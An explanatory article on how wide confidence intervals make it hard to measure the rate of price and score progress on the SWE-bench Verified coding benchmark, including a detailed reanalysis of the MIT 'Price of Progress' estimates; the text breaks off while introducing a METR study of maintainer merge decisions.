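# Confidence bounds on AI benchmark progress when few models have been evaluated: the case of SWE-bench Verified

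## What does it mean to put a confidence bound on benchmark progress?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to compare AI models. As developers release new models, an analyst can fit a line to the scores over time to estimate a rate of progress, such as a gain of so many percentage points a year. The estimate is uncertain because individual models score above and below the line, and a different set of models would have produced a somewhat different line. Confidence bounds are the two ends of the range of rates that remain compatible with the data once the analyst allows for this uncertainty. The range is usually narrow when many models have been evaluated, but with only a few it can be wide enough to include rapid progress, no progress and decline.

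*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimated how fast the price of reaching a given score fell on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. Its estimate from 13 data points was a 4.7-fold fall per year, but the confidence bounds were wide enough to include no fall at all.

### The benchmark

SWE-bench Verified comes from a larger test, *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023), which has 2,294 problems from 12 popular Python projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. Each problem is based on an "issue", a report of a bug or a missing feature, that the project had since resolved. The best model tested in the paper, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the problems.

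The test itself caused part of that failure. Some issue descriptions were too vague to act on, and some automated checks required details that the description never mentioned. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (OpenAI, 2024) reports that 93 Python developers reviewed 1,699 of the problems, with three developers assigned to each. OpenAI discarded any problem in which at least one of the three found a serious fault, which removed 68.3% of them. OpenAI and the original authors then assembled 500 tasks from the remainder, keeping as many of the long ones as they could, and released them in August 2024.

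One of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified concerns SymPy, a library for symbolic algebra. A function named kernS crashes on the input (2*x)/(x-1) because it uses a variable before giving it a value. The AI system receives a report of this bug and the code as it stood before the repair, and has to edit the code to fix it. Two groups of tests then check the edit, or "patch". Tests in the first group fail on the broken code and should pass once the bug is fixed. Tests in the second group passed before the edit and should still pass, which guards against repairs that break something else. The system never sees the tests, and a task counts as solved only if all of them pass. The system's score, or resolved rate, is the share of tasks it solves.

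Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, note that annotators estimated about 90% of the tasks would take an experienced engineer less than an hour, and only three would take more than four hours. They also note that nearly half of the tasks come from one project, the web framework Django. A rising score therefore means progress at short, well-described repairs to well-known Python projects, which is much narrower than progress at software engineering.

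A language model on its own only produces text. To work on a repository it needs a scaffold, the software around the model that lets it read files, run commands and edit code. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, calls the model and its scaffold together an "agent", and the benchmark tests the agent. Scores therefore depend on the scaffold as well as the model, which matters a great deal when drawing a trend. Brand and Denain ran the model DeepSeek R1-0528 with their own tools and got 33%, while its developer reported 57.6% with a different scaffold. On an earlier and easier selection of SWE-bench tasks, OpenAI found that GPT-4's score ranged from 2.7% to 28.3% depending on the scaffold.

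Testers have dealt with this by holding the scaffold fixed. The benchmark's website, SWE-bench, has a separate comparison in which every model uses the same minimal program with only a command line, though the site warns that results from the program's first and second major versions are not necessarily comparable. Epoch AI, a research group, runs the benchmark on 484 of the 500 tasks. Its *SWE-bench Verified* page reports that a February 2026 overhaul of the scaffold, environments and token limits raised scores significantly. Combining runs from before and after the overhaul would mix its effect with differences between models, and the group's default chart now excludes the older runs.

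The best scores on SWE-bench Verified have risen most of the way to 100%. When the benchmark launched in August 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 33.2% with the best scaffold available. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the record rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to February 2026. OpenAI then stopped reporting the benchmark because of faulty tests and signs that models had seen the solutions in training. Other developers continued to report scores. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published in June, gives 95% and 95.5%, respectively, and in July Anthropic reported 96.0% for Claude Opus 5, averaged over five trials. Vals AI, an independent testing company, maintained its *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard until it archived the benchmark as saturated. The leaderboard's final update,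 in September 2026, lists Claude Opus 5 at 97.0%.

### Three quantities that go by the name of progress

Going from 33.2% to 96.0% in just under two years is a gain of about 32 points a year, which is progress in the most familiar sense, the change in score over time. A score cannot pass 100%, so the gain in points has to shrink as models approach the ceiling, even if they keep improving. Analysts often avoid this problem by converting a score p into its logit, ln(p/(1−p)), which has no upper or lower limit. A steady rise of one logit a year would take a score from 50%, where the logit is 0, to 73% after one year and 88% after two.

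Someone who pays for the work may care more about a second quantity, the price of a fixed score over time. On the Vals AI leaderboard, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 88.6% of the tasks at an average cost of $1.92 each, while a DeepSeek model, V4 Flash 0731, solved 88.8% at about one cent each, a price difference of nearly two hundred times for practically the same score. A price trend combines many such comparisons to estimate how much less an agent with the same score costs each year. Prices tend to fall by proportions, so the analyst fits a line to the logarithm of the price and converts its slope into an annual reduction factor, which is the number of times cheaper a given score becomes in a year. Zero progress in prices is a factor of 1, or a slope of zero in the logarithm, and a factor below 1 means that the score became more expensive.

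The third quantity, the time horizon, comes from other sets of tasks. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how it is measured by METR, a research organisation that tests what AI agents can do unaided. METR first estimates how long each task takes a human expert. For each agent, it then fits a curve relating the chance of success to task length. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve passes through a stated probability, usually 50%. A 50% horizon of two hours means that the agent succeeds about half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours.

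A single study can have weak evidence for one of these quantities and strong evidence for another. Gundlach and colleagues could not exclude a constant price on SWE-bench Verified. They also fitted a trend to scores, using only the five models in their data that had set a new record when they appeared, and found a rise of 1.00 logit a year with a standard error of 0.20. Those two numbers imply a 95% interval from about 0.4 to 1.6 (the study does not report one), which is well above zero. The trend in scores was clearer than the trend in prices, even though the price fit used 13 data points, because the five scores lay close to their fitted line. Some of that closeness comes from the selection, since a series of record scores can only go up.

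For time horizons, by contrast, the trend is much better established than any single model's estimate. METR (2026) describes its intervals for single models as still very wide, and for Claude Opus 4.5 the upper bound was 2.3 times the estimate. But METR's original data showed horizons doubling about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. That is some ten doublings, or a thousandfold increase, so an error of about a factor of two in one model barely changes the slope. The newest models are the hardest to place. The essay *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* puts Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours but does not take the figure literally, because the task set has few tasks that long, and many of those have human completion times that were guessed rather than measured.

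### From five scores to an interval

The rise from 33.2% to 96.0% is based on two observations. A straight line fits any two points exactly, so these two give a rate of progress but no estimate of its uncertainty. Estimating the uncertainty requires at least a third model, because it depends on how far the models' scores fall from the line.

Suppose testers run five models over two years, one every six months, and they score 30, 50, 40, 65 and 55%. Least squares, the usual method for fitting a trend line, chooses the line that minimizes the sum of the squared vertical distances between the line and the scores. Its slope, the trend slope, is the estimated change in score per year across the models tested. To calculate it, we multiply each model's date minus the average date (1 year) by its score minus the average score (48%). The five products add up to 32.5. The squared date differences,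 1, 0.25, 0, 0.25 and 1, add up to 2.5. Dividing 32.5 by 2.5 gives a slope of 13 percentage points a year.

| Date (years) | Score (%) | Fitted line (%) | Distance from line (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 35.0 | −5.0 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 41.5 | +8.5 |
| 1 | 40 | 48.0 | −8.0 |
| 1.5 | 65 | 54.5 | +10.5 |
| 2 | 55 | 61.0 | −6.0 |

The last column shows the residual scatter, which is how far individual models lie from the fitted trend. Squaring the five distances, adding them (307.5), dividing by the number of models minus two, and taking the square root gives a single summary, s, of 10.1 points. We subtract two because fitting the line means estimating two quantities from the data, its height and its slope, which leaves three independent pieces of information, called degrees of freedom.

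From s follows the standard error of the slope, which is the typical distance between an estimate and the true value if the study were repeated:

SE = s / √( Σ (tᵢ − t̄)² )

Here tᵢ is the date of each model and t̄ is the average date. In the example, the standard error is 10.1 divided by the square root of 2.5, or 6.4 points a year. The standard error falls in proportion to the scatter. It also falls with more models, because each one away from the average date adds a term to the sum. Models at the far ends of the period add the most, because the distance in time is squared. Five models crowded into three months would give a very imprecise estimate of the yearly rate, however good the tests were.

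A confidence interval is the estimate plus or minus a multiple of the standard error. The method behind a 95% interval captures the true value in 95% of repeated studies. With a large sample the multiple is about 1.96. With three degrees of freedom it is 3.18, because s is only a rough estimate when it comes from so few distances, and the five models may happen to lie unusually close to their line. A small sample therefore widens the interval through both a larger standard error and a larger multiple. The 95% interval in the example is 13 plus or minus 20.4, or about −7 to +33 points a year. A 90% interval, the kind that Gundlach and colleagues report, uses a multiple of 2.35 and runs from about −2 to +28, which also includes zero.

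The interval describes the underlying rate of progress that produced the five scores. The last two models in the table, at 65% and 55%, clearly did better than the first three, none of which scored above 50%, but this pattern is weaker evidence about the underlying rate than it looks. A steady upward trend would put the two highest of five different scores in the last two places, but a random ordering would also do so one time in ten.

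"Repeated" here refers to an imagined repetition in which developers release another set of models on the same dates, with the same underlying trend but different luck in training, different choices of size and different scaffolds. The calculation also assumes that the trend is a straight line, that the scatter around it is roughly bell-shaped and about equally large throughout, and that one model's distance from the line does not help predict the next one's. Hardly any of this can be checked with five points. The interval from −7 to +33 is correct if those assumptions hold, but it may be too narrow if they do not, for instance when several of the models come from one developer and share its strengths.

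A confidence interval describes a completed study, but a planner also needs to know what a study is likely to find. Power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if that effect is real. Suppose the true slope in the example is 13 points a year and the true scatter is about 10 points. A study of five models at those dates would then have about a 30% chance of producing a 95% interval that excludes zero. Otherwise, it would fail to detect a trend that would add 65 points in five years if it continued.

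### Why 500 tasks can still be a sample of five

SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, so five models produce 2,500 verdicts of solved or unsolved, which is a large sample for some questions. If an agent has an even chance of solving each task, and the tasks are a random draw from the kind of work in question, its score has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points. Scores on shorter tests are less precise. *SWE-rebench V2* (2026), which collects software tasks in many programming languages, reports results on 60 Go tasks, where the leading model, GLM-4.7, scored 17.2% with a 95% interval from 8.7 to 25.8%. This interval describes the uncertainty in one model's score and gives no information about how fast models improve.

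For a trend, the unit of observation is the model. Each model contributes one date and one score, whether the score rests on 60 tasks or 5,000. Adding tasks makes each score more precise but doesn't increase the number of observations in the trend.

In the invented example, an analyst who forgets this and enters the 2,500 verdicts into the regression as independent observations still gets a slope of 13 points a year, but the standard error drops from 6.4 to about 1.4. The 95% interval shrinks to roughly 10 to 16, which appears to rule out zero. But the calculation treats the 500 verdicts on each model as 500 separate pieces of evidence about change over time, when they all share that model's date, training and scaffold. If the model at 1.5 years was unusually good for its date, all 500 of its verdicts carry the same distortion. The narrow interval reflects uncertainty about how these five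 models would do on other tasks, whereas measuring progress requires generalizing to other models.

In the example, models lay about 10 points from the line, several times the 2.2 points that the choice of tasks would explain, so most of the scatter would have to come from differences between the agents. Real agents do differ that much for reasons unrelated to their dates. Some developers build for low cost and others for the highest score. Scores also depend on the scaffold. Vals AI reports GPT 5.5 at 82.6% with its standard scaffold and at 76.4% with Codex, OpenAI's own coding tool.

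A dataset can have more entries than models. The Vals AI leaderboard has 88 rows but only 85 different models, because GPT 5.5 appears with three scaffolds and Claude Opus 4.8 with two. In the SWE-bench Verified data of Gundlach and colleagues, 21 data points come from 19 models, because a model is entered again whenever its price changes. Such a repeat entry has a new price and date but the same score, so it adds less information about the trend than a twentieth model would.

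## Which estimate could not rule out zero progress, and why was its interval so wide?

Hans Gundlach, Jayson Lynch, Matthias Mertens and Neil Thompson at MIT released *The Price of Progress* in November 2025 and revised it in March 2026. The paper estimates that the price on SWE-bench Verified fell 4.7-fold a year, with a 90% interval from 0.68-fold to 32-fold. At the lower end, the price would have risen by 47% a year, and at the upper end it would have fallen by 97%.

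### How the study measured prices

Estimating a price trend requires the cost of running each model on the benchmark and the date on which that cost applied. Few evaluators publish such costs, so the researchers calculated them by multiplying the number of tokens each model used by the price per token. (Tokens are the short pieces of text that providers use to measure and charge for a model's work.) The token counts and each model's score came from Epoch AI's benchmark data. The prices came from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models and their prices. The researchers took its past prices from copies of its web pages in the Internet Archive, though many of those copies failed to load.

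For each model, they used the lowest price from any provider. They entered a model again when that price fell but left out price rises, which they attributed to cheap providers dropping old models. Omitting the rises could exaggerate a decline, but probably not by much on SWE-bench Verified, because nearly all the models in that part of the data are proprietary and their owners rarely change prices after release.

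The cost of a run is harder to measure on SWE-bench Verified than on a written exam. An agent works in many steps, and the model receives the whole conversation so far at each step, so token use grows with the square of the number of steps, according to Epoch AI. Most providers charge less for cached tokens, which are text the model has recently processed, and these made up a significant part of the cost. Gundlach and colleagues had no historical prices for cached tokens, so they applied the vendors' current prices to every date. They could ignore cached tokens on the science exam in their data because there were only about a twentieth as many of them as of other tokens, and each cost about a tenth as much.

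The data run from April 2024 to November 2025 and cover three benchmarks. GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in physics, chemistry and biology at PhD level, has the most data, with 138 points from 93 models. SWE-bench Verified has the least, with 21 points from 19 models. The third benchmark is OTIS Mock AIME, a practice version of an American mathematics competition. The data include only models that Epoch AI had tested and that the researchers could match to a price at Artificial Analysis. Cost probably limited the number of models too, since running SWE-bench Verified on some of them cost thousands of dollars.

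The researchers then fitted this equation to each benchmark separately:

log(price) = β₀ + β₁ · logit(score) + β₂ · date + error

The coefficient β₁ measures how much more a higher score costs at a given time. β₂ is the yearly change in the logarithm of the price among models with the same score, so the annual reduction factor is e^(−β₂). The equation has to include the score because newer models tend to be better and more expensive to run. On SWE-bench Verified, the average cost of a run across all scores stayed roughly constant.

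The study's main estimates use only the Pareto sample, which leaves out any model that an earlier model had beaten on both score and price. The researchers chose this sample because a buyer who cares about cost would ignore the excluded models, but the filter can also bias the trend. The filter kept 13 of the 21 data points on SWE-bench Verified.

The study also regresses scores on date and price, and the coefficients show where the 4.7 comes from. Among the 13 points, scores rose by 1.10 logits each year, equivalent to going from 50% to 75%, while the cost of a run roughly doubled. At any one time, a score one logit higher cost about seven times as much. The study reports neither the doubling nor the factor of seven, but both follow from its coefficients. If the price of a given score had stayed the same, a rise of 1.10 logits would have made a run eight or nine times as expensive. The cost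 only roughly doubled, so the price of a given score must have fallen by a factor of four to five each year.

The estimated fall in price therefore depends on an estimate of how much more a better score costs. If each additional logit actually multiplied the cost by three instead of seven, the same doubling in cost and the same rise in scores would give a fall of only about 1.7-fold a year. This premium and the trend are both estimated from the same thirteen data points.

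### What the study found

| Benchmark and sample | Data points | Annual reduction factor | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, Pareto sample | 13 | 4.675 | 0.680 to 32.156 |
| SWE-bench Verified, all models | 21 | 1.603 | 0.373 to 6.881 |
| GPQA-Diamond, Pareto sample | 53 | 5.315 | 2.449 to 11.534 |
| GPQA-Diamond, all models | 135 | 3.769 | 2.085 to 6.814 |
| GPQA-Diamond, all open-weight models | 72 | 1.214 | 0.607 to 2.426 |
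| AIME, Pareto sample | 42 | 11.664 | 5.250 to 25.911 |
| AIME, all models | 109 | 6.988 | 3.687 to 13.243 |

Both SWE-bench Verified intervals include 1, which means no change in price. Using all 21 data points, including the eight excluded from the Pareto sample, gives a proportionally narrower interval, with an upper bound 18 times its lower bound, compared with 47 times for the Pareto sample. It also gives a much lower central estimate of 1.6, which is closer to no progress.

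On GPQA-Diamond, the interval for all open-weight models (those anyone can download and run) also includes 1, so it cannot rule out zero progress either, even though it rests on 72 data points. That estimate is itself close to 1, and the data exclude anything faster than about a 2.4-fold fall. The Pareto estimate for SWE-bench Verified, by contrast, is far from 1, and its interval includes 1 only because it is so wide. The study has no open-weight estimate for SWE-bench Verified because Epoch AI had tested almost no open-weight models on it.

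To remove the part of the price fall that comes from cheaper hardware, Gundlach and colleagues divided their estimates and both bounds by 1.43, which corresponds to a 30% yearly fall in hardware cost. That leaves a 3.3-fold fall a year for the Pareto sample on SWE-bench Verified, with an interval from 0.48 to 22.5, and a 1.1-fold fall for all 21 points, with an interval from 0.26 to 4.8. Dividing by a single number treats the hardware gain as exactly known, so the ratio between the upper and lower bounds doesn't change. The divisor may also be slightly too large. The Epoch AI analysis they cite found a 30% yearly improvement in performance per dollar, which corresponds to a divisor of 1.30 and would leave a 3.6-fold fall for the Pareto sample.

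### Two summaries of one estimate

The study's abstract includes software engineering among the kinds of benchmark on which prices fell "around" five- to tenfold a year, but its conclusion describes the bounds for SWE-bench Verified as "consistent with there having been no progress at all".

Both passages follow from the first row of the table. The abstract refers to the central estimate of 4.7, which is close to the 5.3 for GPQA-Diamond. The conclusion refers to the interval, which runs from 0.68 to 32. If the SWE-bench Verified estimate had been as precise as the one for GPQA-Diamond, its interval would have run from about 2.2 to 10, and the two passages would have been consistent.

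The abstract still gives too strong an impression because it presents the three benchmarks together, with no mention that the evidence for one is much weaker. Gundlach and colleagues were more careful in their abstract for a workshop at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. They reported that prices had fallen considerably on GPQA-Diamond but called the result for SWE-bench Verified uncertain.

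The abstract's grouping matters partly because prices fall at different rates on different benchmarks. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimated a 13-fold fall a year across five benchmarks, with 7- to 10-fold on games and 16- to 19-fold on mathematics. None of the five tests software engineering. The estimated fall also depends on how a study counts cost. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found that prices adjusted for model quality fell by 0.73 on the logarithmic scale, or about half, in a year. But the price per completed task stopped falling, because reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer, used more tokens. The run costs in the MIT study include such extra tokens. The lower part of the interval, which includes a flat price for software work, is therefore plausible.

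### The evidence on scores

Prices at a fixed score could have stayed flat while models became much better at the benchmark. Gundlach and colleagues separately estimated the trend in scores, in logits a year, for all models, for the Pareto sample and for the frontier sample of five record-setting models. The last column below adds 90% intervals calculated from their standard errors.

| Sample | Data points | Rise in logits a year | Standard error | Implied 90% interval |
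|---|---|---|---|---|
| All models | 21 | 0.83 | 0.50 | −0.03 to 1.69 |
| Pareto sample | 13 | 1.10 | 0.57 | 0.08 to 2.12 |
| Frontier sample | 5 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.53 to 1.47 |

The three estimates are similar, but only the frontier sample, in which scores cannot fall, gives an interval well above zero. The interval for all models just includes zero, so a sample that mixes small and cheap models with the best ones does not firmly establish that scores rose at all.

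The study also estimated how fast scores rose among models of the same price. For the Pareto sample, the estimate was 0.89 logits a year with a standard error of 0.33, which implies a 90% interval from about 0.3 to 1.5. This interval excludes zero, while the price interval, which comes from the same 13 points, includes it. The data therefore show fairly clearly that a fixed budget bought a higher score each year, but they don't establish that a fixed score became cheaper.

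The two claims would be equivalent if every model lay exactly on the trend, but they differ because models scatter around it. Least squares assumes that all of the scatter is in the quantity being predicted. A model that is unusually expensive for its score therefore counts as noise in the price when an analyst predicts price from score and date, but as an unusually low scorer for its price when the analyst predicts score from price and date. The two fits produce different lines, and the gap between them grows with the scatter.

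On SWE-bench Verified the gap is large. In the score regression, a tenfold higher price was associated with a score 0.73 logits higher. (The study does not state the base of its logarithm in that table, but base 10 reproduces its other results.) Each year added 0.89 logits, as much as a price about 17 times higher. Fitted this way, the 13 points imply that the price of a fixed score fell by a factor of about 17 each year, compared with 4.7 in the study's own price regression. The truth could lie between the two, depending on how much of the scatter is in prices and how much is in scores. The 90% interval of 0.68 to 32 happens to contain both numbers, but it was calculated on the assumption that the study's choice of equation is correct.

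### Recovering the standard error

The study reports intervals for its price trends but not standard errors, which we can calculate from the intervals. On a logarithmic scale, the estimate of 4.675 becomes 1.54, and the bounds of 0.680 and 32.156 become −0.39 and 3.47. The interval is then symmetrical, at 1.54 ± 1.93.

The price equation has three coefficients to estimate, β₀, β₁ and β₂, so 13 data points leave ten degrees of freedom. Assuming that the researchers used the ordinary t distribution, a 90% interval then extends 1.81 standard errors on either side of the estimate. Dividing the interval's half-width, 1.93, by 1.81 gives a standard error of about 1.06. Zero on this scale means no change in price. The estimate of 1.54 is only 1.45 standard errors above zero, and it would have to be more than 1.81 standard errors above for the interval to exclude zero.

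For the Pareto sample on GPQA-Diamond, the same steps give 1.67 plus or minus 0.77. With 50 degrees of freedom, the multiple is 1.68, so the standard error is 0.46. The estimated trend for SWE-bench Verified is nearly the same, at 1.54, but its standard error is 2.3 times as large.

### Why the standard error was so large

The formula for the standard error of a slope needs one more term when the equation contains a second variable:

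SE = s / √( Sxx · (1 − R²) )

Here s is the residual scatter, now measured in the logarithm of the price. Sxx is the spread of the dates, calculated as in a one-variable trend by summing their squared distances from the average date. R² is the overlap between date and score, the share of the variation in one that a straight-line relation with the other accounts for. It runs from 0, when newer models score no better than older ones on average, to 1, when a model's date determines its score exactly.

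Overlap matters because the equation has to separate the effect of a later date from the effect of a higher score. If every new model scored higher than the one before by an amount exactly proportional to the time between them, no two models from different dates would share a score, and it would be impossible to tell whether the later date or the higher score had changed the price. R² would be 1, the denominator would be zero and the standard error would be infinite. Real data are less extreme, but only the variation in dates that scores do not explain helps to estimate the price trend.

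The study's regressions of score on date show how much the two overlap. In the Pareto sample, R² was 0.24 for SWE-bench Verified and 0.41 for GPQA-Diamond, so overlap raised the standard error by 15% and 30%, respectively. Overlap made the SWE-bench Verified estimate less precise, but it cannot explain why that estimate was less precise than the one for GPQA-Diamond, where the overlap was greater.

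The interval is wide mostly because there are few data points. For dates with a given variance, Sxx grows in proportion to the number of points, so the standard error shrinks with the square root of that number. Having 13 points instead of 53 would by itself make the standard error on SWE-bench Verified √(53/13) = 2.0 times as large. The actual ratio is 2.3. The table below splits that ratio into its parts and adds the effect of the larger multiple.

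| Part | SWE-bench Verified relative to GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|
| Number of data points | × 2.02 |
| Overlap between date and score | × 0.88 |
| Residual scatter relative to the variation in dates | × 1.29 |
| **Standard error** | **2.30** |
| Multiple from the t distribution | × 1.08 |
| **Half-width of the interval** | **2.49** |

The third row is what remains after accounting for the first two. The SWE-bench Verified prices may have been further from their fitted trend, the dates may have covered a shorter period, or both may be true. If the dates in each sample were evenly spaced over 18 months, for example, a typical model's price would have differed from the fitted price by a factor of about three on GPQA-Diamond and nearly five on SWE-bench Verified. The SWE-bench Verified factor is as large as the estimated fall in price over a year.

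Differences of that size are plausible for agents. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a Princeton University project that records agents' costs and scores, lists three models from August to October 2024 on SWE-bench Verified. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 38.0% of the tasks for $67, GPT-4o solved 29.8% for $80, and o1-mini, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, solved 27.2% for $367. The lowest scorer cost more than five times as much as the highest. The Pareto filter would remove o1-mini because GPT-4o appeared earlier, scored higher and cost less.

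The filter also made the SWE-bench Verified prices in the MIT data follow the equation more closely. Date and score together account for only 16% of the variation in log price among all 21 points, but for 63% among the 13 that remain after filtering. The figure for the Pareto sample on GPQA-Diamond is 83%. However, the filter removed more than a third of the SWE-bench Verified data, and the standard error rose from about 0.84 to 1.06.

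The comparison may also make the larger GPQA-Diamond sample look more precise than it is, because 45 of its 138 points are repeat entries. A model that is expensive for its score will probably still be so after a price cut. Its entries therefore share part of their error, and the published interval for GPQA-Diamond may be too narrow. SWE-bench Verified has only two repeat entries, so they affect its interval less.

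### From a standard error to a 47-fold range

With a very large sample, the multiple for a 90% interval would be 1.64. With ten degrees of freedom, it is 1.81, which is 10% larger. Applied to the same standard error, the smaller multiple would have given an interval from 0.81 to 27, with an upper bound 33 times the lower one. In the published interval, the upper bound is 47 times the lower one. Using the t distribution therefore widened the interval, but the interval would have included 1 either way.

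A 10% change has such a large effect because the calculation is done on a logarithmic scale. We convert the bounds back into prices by raising e to the power of each one, so adding 1.93 to a logarithm multiplies the price factor by 6.9, and subtracting 1.93 divides it by 6.9. The interval therefore runs from 4.7 divided by 6.9 to 4.7 multiplied by 6.9, which makes its upper end about 47 times its lower end.

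On GPQA-Diamond, the half-width of 0.77 on the logarithmic scale means multiplying and dividing the estimate by 2.2, so the upper bound is only 4.7 times the lower one. The half-width on SWE-bench Verified is two and a half times as large, but after conversion from the logarithmic scale, the ratio between the bounds is ten times as large. Anyone who compares the published bounds by eye will therefore overestimate how much worse the SWE-bench Verified data are.

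The conversion also makes the interval look lopsided. The bounds of 0.68 and 32 each differ from 4.7 by a factor of about 7, although 32 looks much further away. The long upper end therefore doesn't mean that very fast progress is more likely than slow progress, and the data support a 32-fold fall and a 47% rise equally.

### How far one model can move the estimate

Even this wide interval depends on the price equation's assumption that prices fall at the same rate at every score, which 13 points are too few to test properly. On GPQA-Diamond, Gundlach and colleagues had enough data to fit separate trends for different score ranges, and found that prices fell 31-fold a year in the highest range but only 1.7-fold in the lowest. If rates vary similarly on SWE-bench Verified, then 4.7 is an average of very different rates, and its value depends on which scores are in the sample.

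Splitting 13 points into score ranges would leave only a few in each. The researchers had seen this problem before. They mention it when discussing *How fast is algorithmic progress in AI inference*, an earlier analysis of token prices by Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, where a high growth rate on GPQA-Diamond came from a score range with only two points. That rate depended entirely on the prices of two models.

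In a fit to 13 points, a single model has less influence than that, but it can still change the result a lot. The most influential models are those near the beginning or end of the period whose scores are not unusual for the sample as a whole. For example, a late model with a middling score provides much of the evidence about what a middling score costs at the end of the period, because most other late models score higher.

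Suppose again that the 13 dates are evenly spaced over 18 months, and that the last model has an average score. If that model had cost five times as much to run, about the typical scatter under the even-spacing assumption, the estimated annual reduction factor would have fallen from 4.7 to 2.7. If it had cost a fifth as much, the factor would have risen to 8.2. A company could cause a change of that size by making its agent take more or fewer steps, even if the underlying trend stayed the same. In the GPQA-Diamond sample, which has 53 points over the same period, making the corresponding model five times as expensive would have lowered the factor only from 5.3 to 4.4.

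## Does an interval that includes zero progress show that progress stopped?

An interval that includes zero shows that the data do not rule out zero. They do not rule out the other values in the interval either, and values near the middle fit the data better than those near the ends. On SWE-bench Verified, the MIT study's estimate of a 4.7-fold yearly fall in price lies 1.45 standard errors from a constant price and just as far from a 22-fold fall. The interval is therefore no stronger evidence that software work stopped getting cheaper than that its price fell by 95% a year.

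The figure of 1.45 is the t-ratio, an estimate divided by its standard error. With ten degrees of freedom, it gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.18. If the price had really been constant, about 18% of such studies would have produced an estimate at least this far from no change in either direction. The p-value is well above 0.05, the usual threshold for calling a result significant. The result is still weak evidence of a fall, because data like these would be roughly three times as likely if the price fell 4.7-fold a year as if it stayed constant.

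Whether the interval includes a constant price also depends on the confidence level. An 80% interval from the same estimate and standard error runs from about 1.1 to 20, which excludes 1, the value for a constant price. A researcher using 80% intervals would have reported that prices fell, based on the same 13 data points.

Medical statisticians have warned about this mistake for decades. In *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, Altman and Bland (1995) object to calling a clinical trial "negative" when it finds no significant difference between treatments. One of their examples is a trial of two treatments for bleeding from swollen veins. The researchers had calculated that they needed 1,800 patients but enrolled only 100, so they had a 5% chance of finding a significant result even if the difference they were looking for was real. They found no significant difference and concluded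 that the treatments were equally effective, although their 95% interval included differences in cure rate of up to 20 percentage points.

The MIT study had more statistical power than that trial, but still too little to reliably detect even a rapid fall in prices. If prices on SWE-bench Verified were falling 5.3-fold a year, as the study estimated for GPQA-Diamond, a study with the same standard error would still fail to exclude a constant price more than half the time.

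Altman and Bland also describe the harm the mistake can do. Only five of 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs after a heart attack found a statistically significant effect, but together the trials showed that the drugs cut deaths by 22%. According to Altman and Bland, doctors were slow to appreciate the main drug, streptokinase, because most of the trials had not reached significance.

### What would count as evidence of no progress

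No study can show that a rate of progress is exactly zero, because every interval has some width. But a study can use equivalence testing to show that the rate is too small to matter. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, recommends this method to psychologists, who often conclude from a non-significant result that an effect is absent.

*Beyond "Non-Significant" Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) describes how to test whether an effect is negligible. The researcher first decides which effects would be too small to matter and sets a lower and an upper bound around them. The researcher then tests whether the data rule out effects above the upper bound and, separately, whether they rule out effects below the lower bound. If both tests succeed at the 5% level, the researcher may conclude that any effect is negligible. A simpler way to apply the same rule is to check that the 90% interval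 lies entirely between the bounds. Drug regulators use this rule to decide whether a copy of a medicine is equivalent to the original, and require the 90% interval for the ratio between the two to lie between 0.80 and 1.25.

The researcher has to choose the bounds before seeing the data, since otherwise they could set them just outside whatever interval resulted. Nobody did this for benchmark prices, so the band in the table below is only an illustration. It treats changes between a doubling and a halving of the price each year (an annual reduction factor between 0.5 and 2) as negligible, which is generous given that prices on some benchmarks fell more than tenfold. The first three intervals come from the MIT study, and the last two are invented.

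| 90% interval for the annual reduction factor | Includes 1? | Inside 0.5 to 2? | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.68 to 32 (SWE-bench Verified, Pareto sample) | Yes | No | Inconclusive |
| 2.4 to 11.5 (GPQA-Diamond, Pareto sample) | No | No | Prices fell |
| 0.61 to 2.4 (GPQA-Diamond, open-weight models) | Yes | No | Inconclusive, but a rapid fall is unlikely |
| 0.8 to 1.3 (invented) | Yes | Yes | No change that matters |
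| 1.1 to 1.5 (invented) | No | Yes | A real fall, but too small to matter |

The first and fourth intervals both include 1, but only the fourth is good evidence that prices barely moved. The first is consistent with both a rise and a very rapid fall. Checking only whether an interval includes 1 would miss this difference.

The SWE-bench Verified data could not have supported "no progress", whatever the estimate. The interval extends from the estimate by a factor of 6.9 in each direction, so even an estimate of exactly 1 would have had an interval from 0.14 to 6.9. If the estimate were exactly 1 and the standard error shrank with the square root of the number of data points, fitting the interval inside the band from 0.5 to 2 would take about 85 points. Fitting it inside the drug regulators' band would take about 800, more than nine times the number of models on the Vals AI leaderboard.

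Showing that progress *stopped* requires even more data, because the claim is that models improved up to some date and not afterwards. The narrow interval therefore has to come from the later period alone, which contains only some of the models.

### METR's study of merge decisions

The best-known argument that progress on SWE-bench Verified had stopped used data on five models from a study METR published in March 2026. The study examined how many of the patches that pass the benchmark's tests would be good enough for the projects themselves. In open-source projects, a programmer submits a change as a "pull request", and the maintainers either merge it or ask for changes.

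METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects (two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest). Together they reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 of the 500 tasks. The patches came from Epoch AI's runs of five models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers did not know which patches came from an AI system. They reviewed each one much as they would a real submission, except that they could not run automated checks and did not expect the patch to include its own tests.

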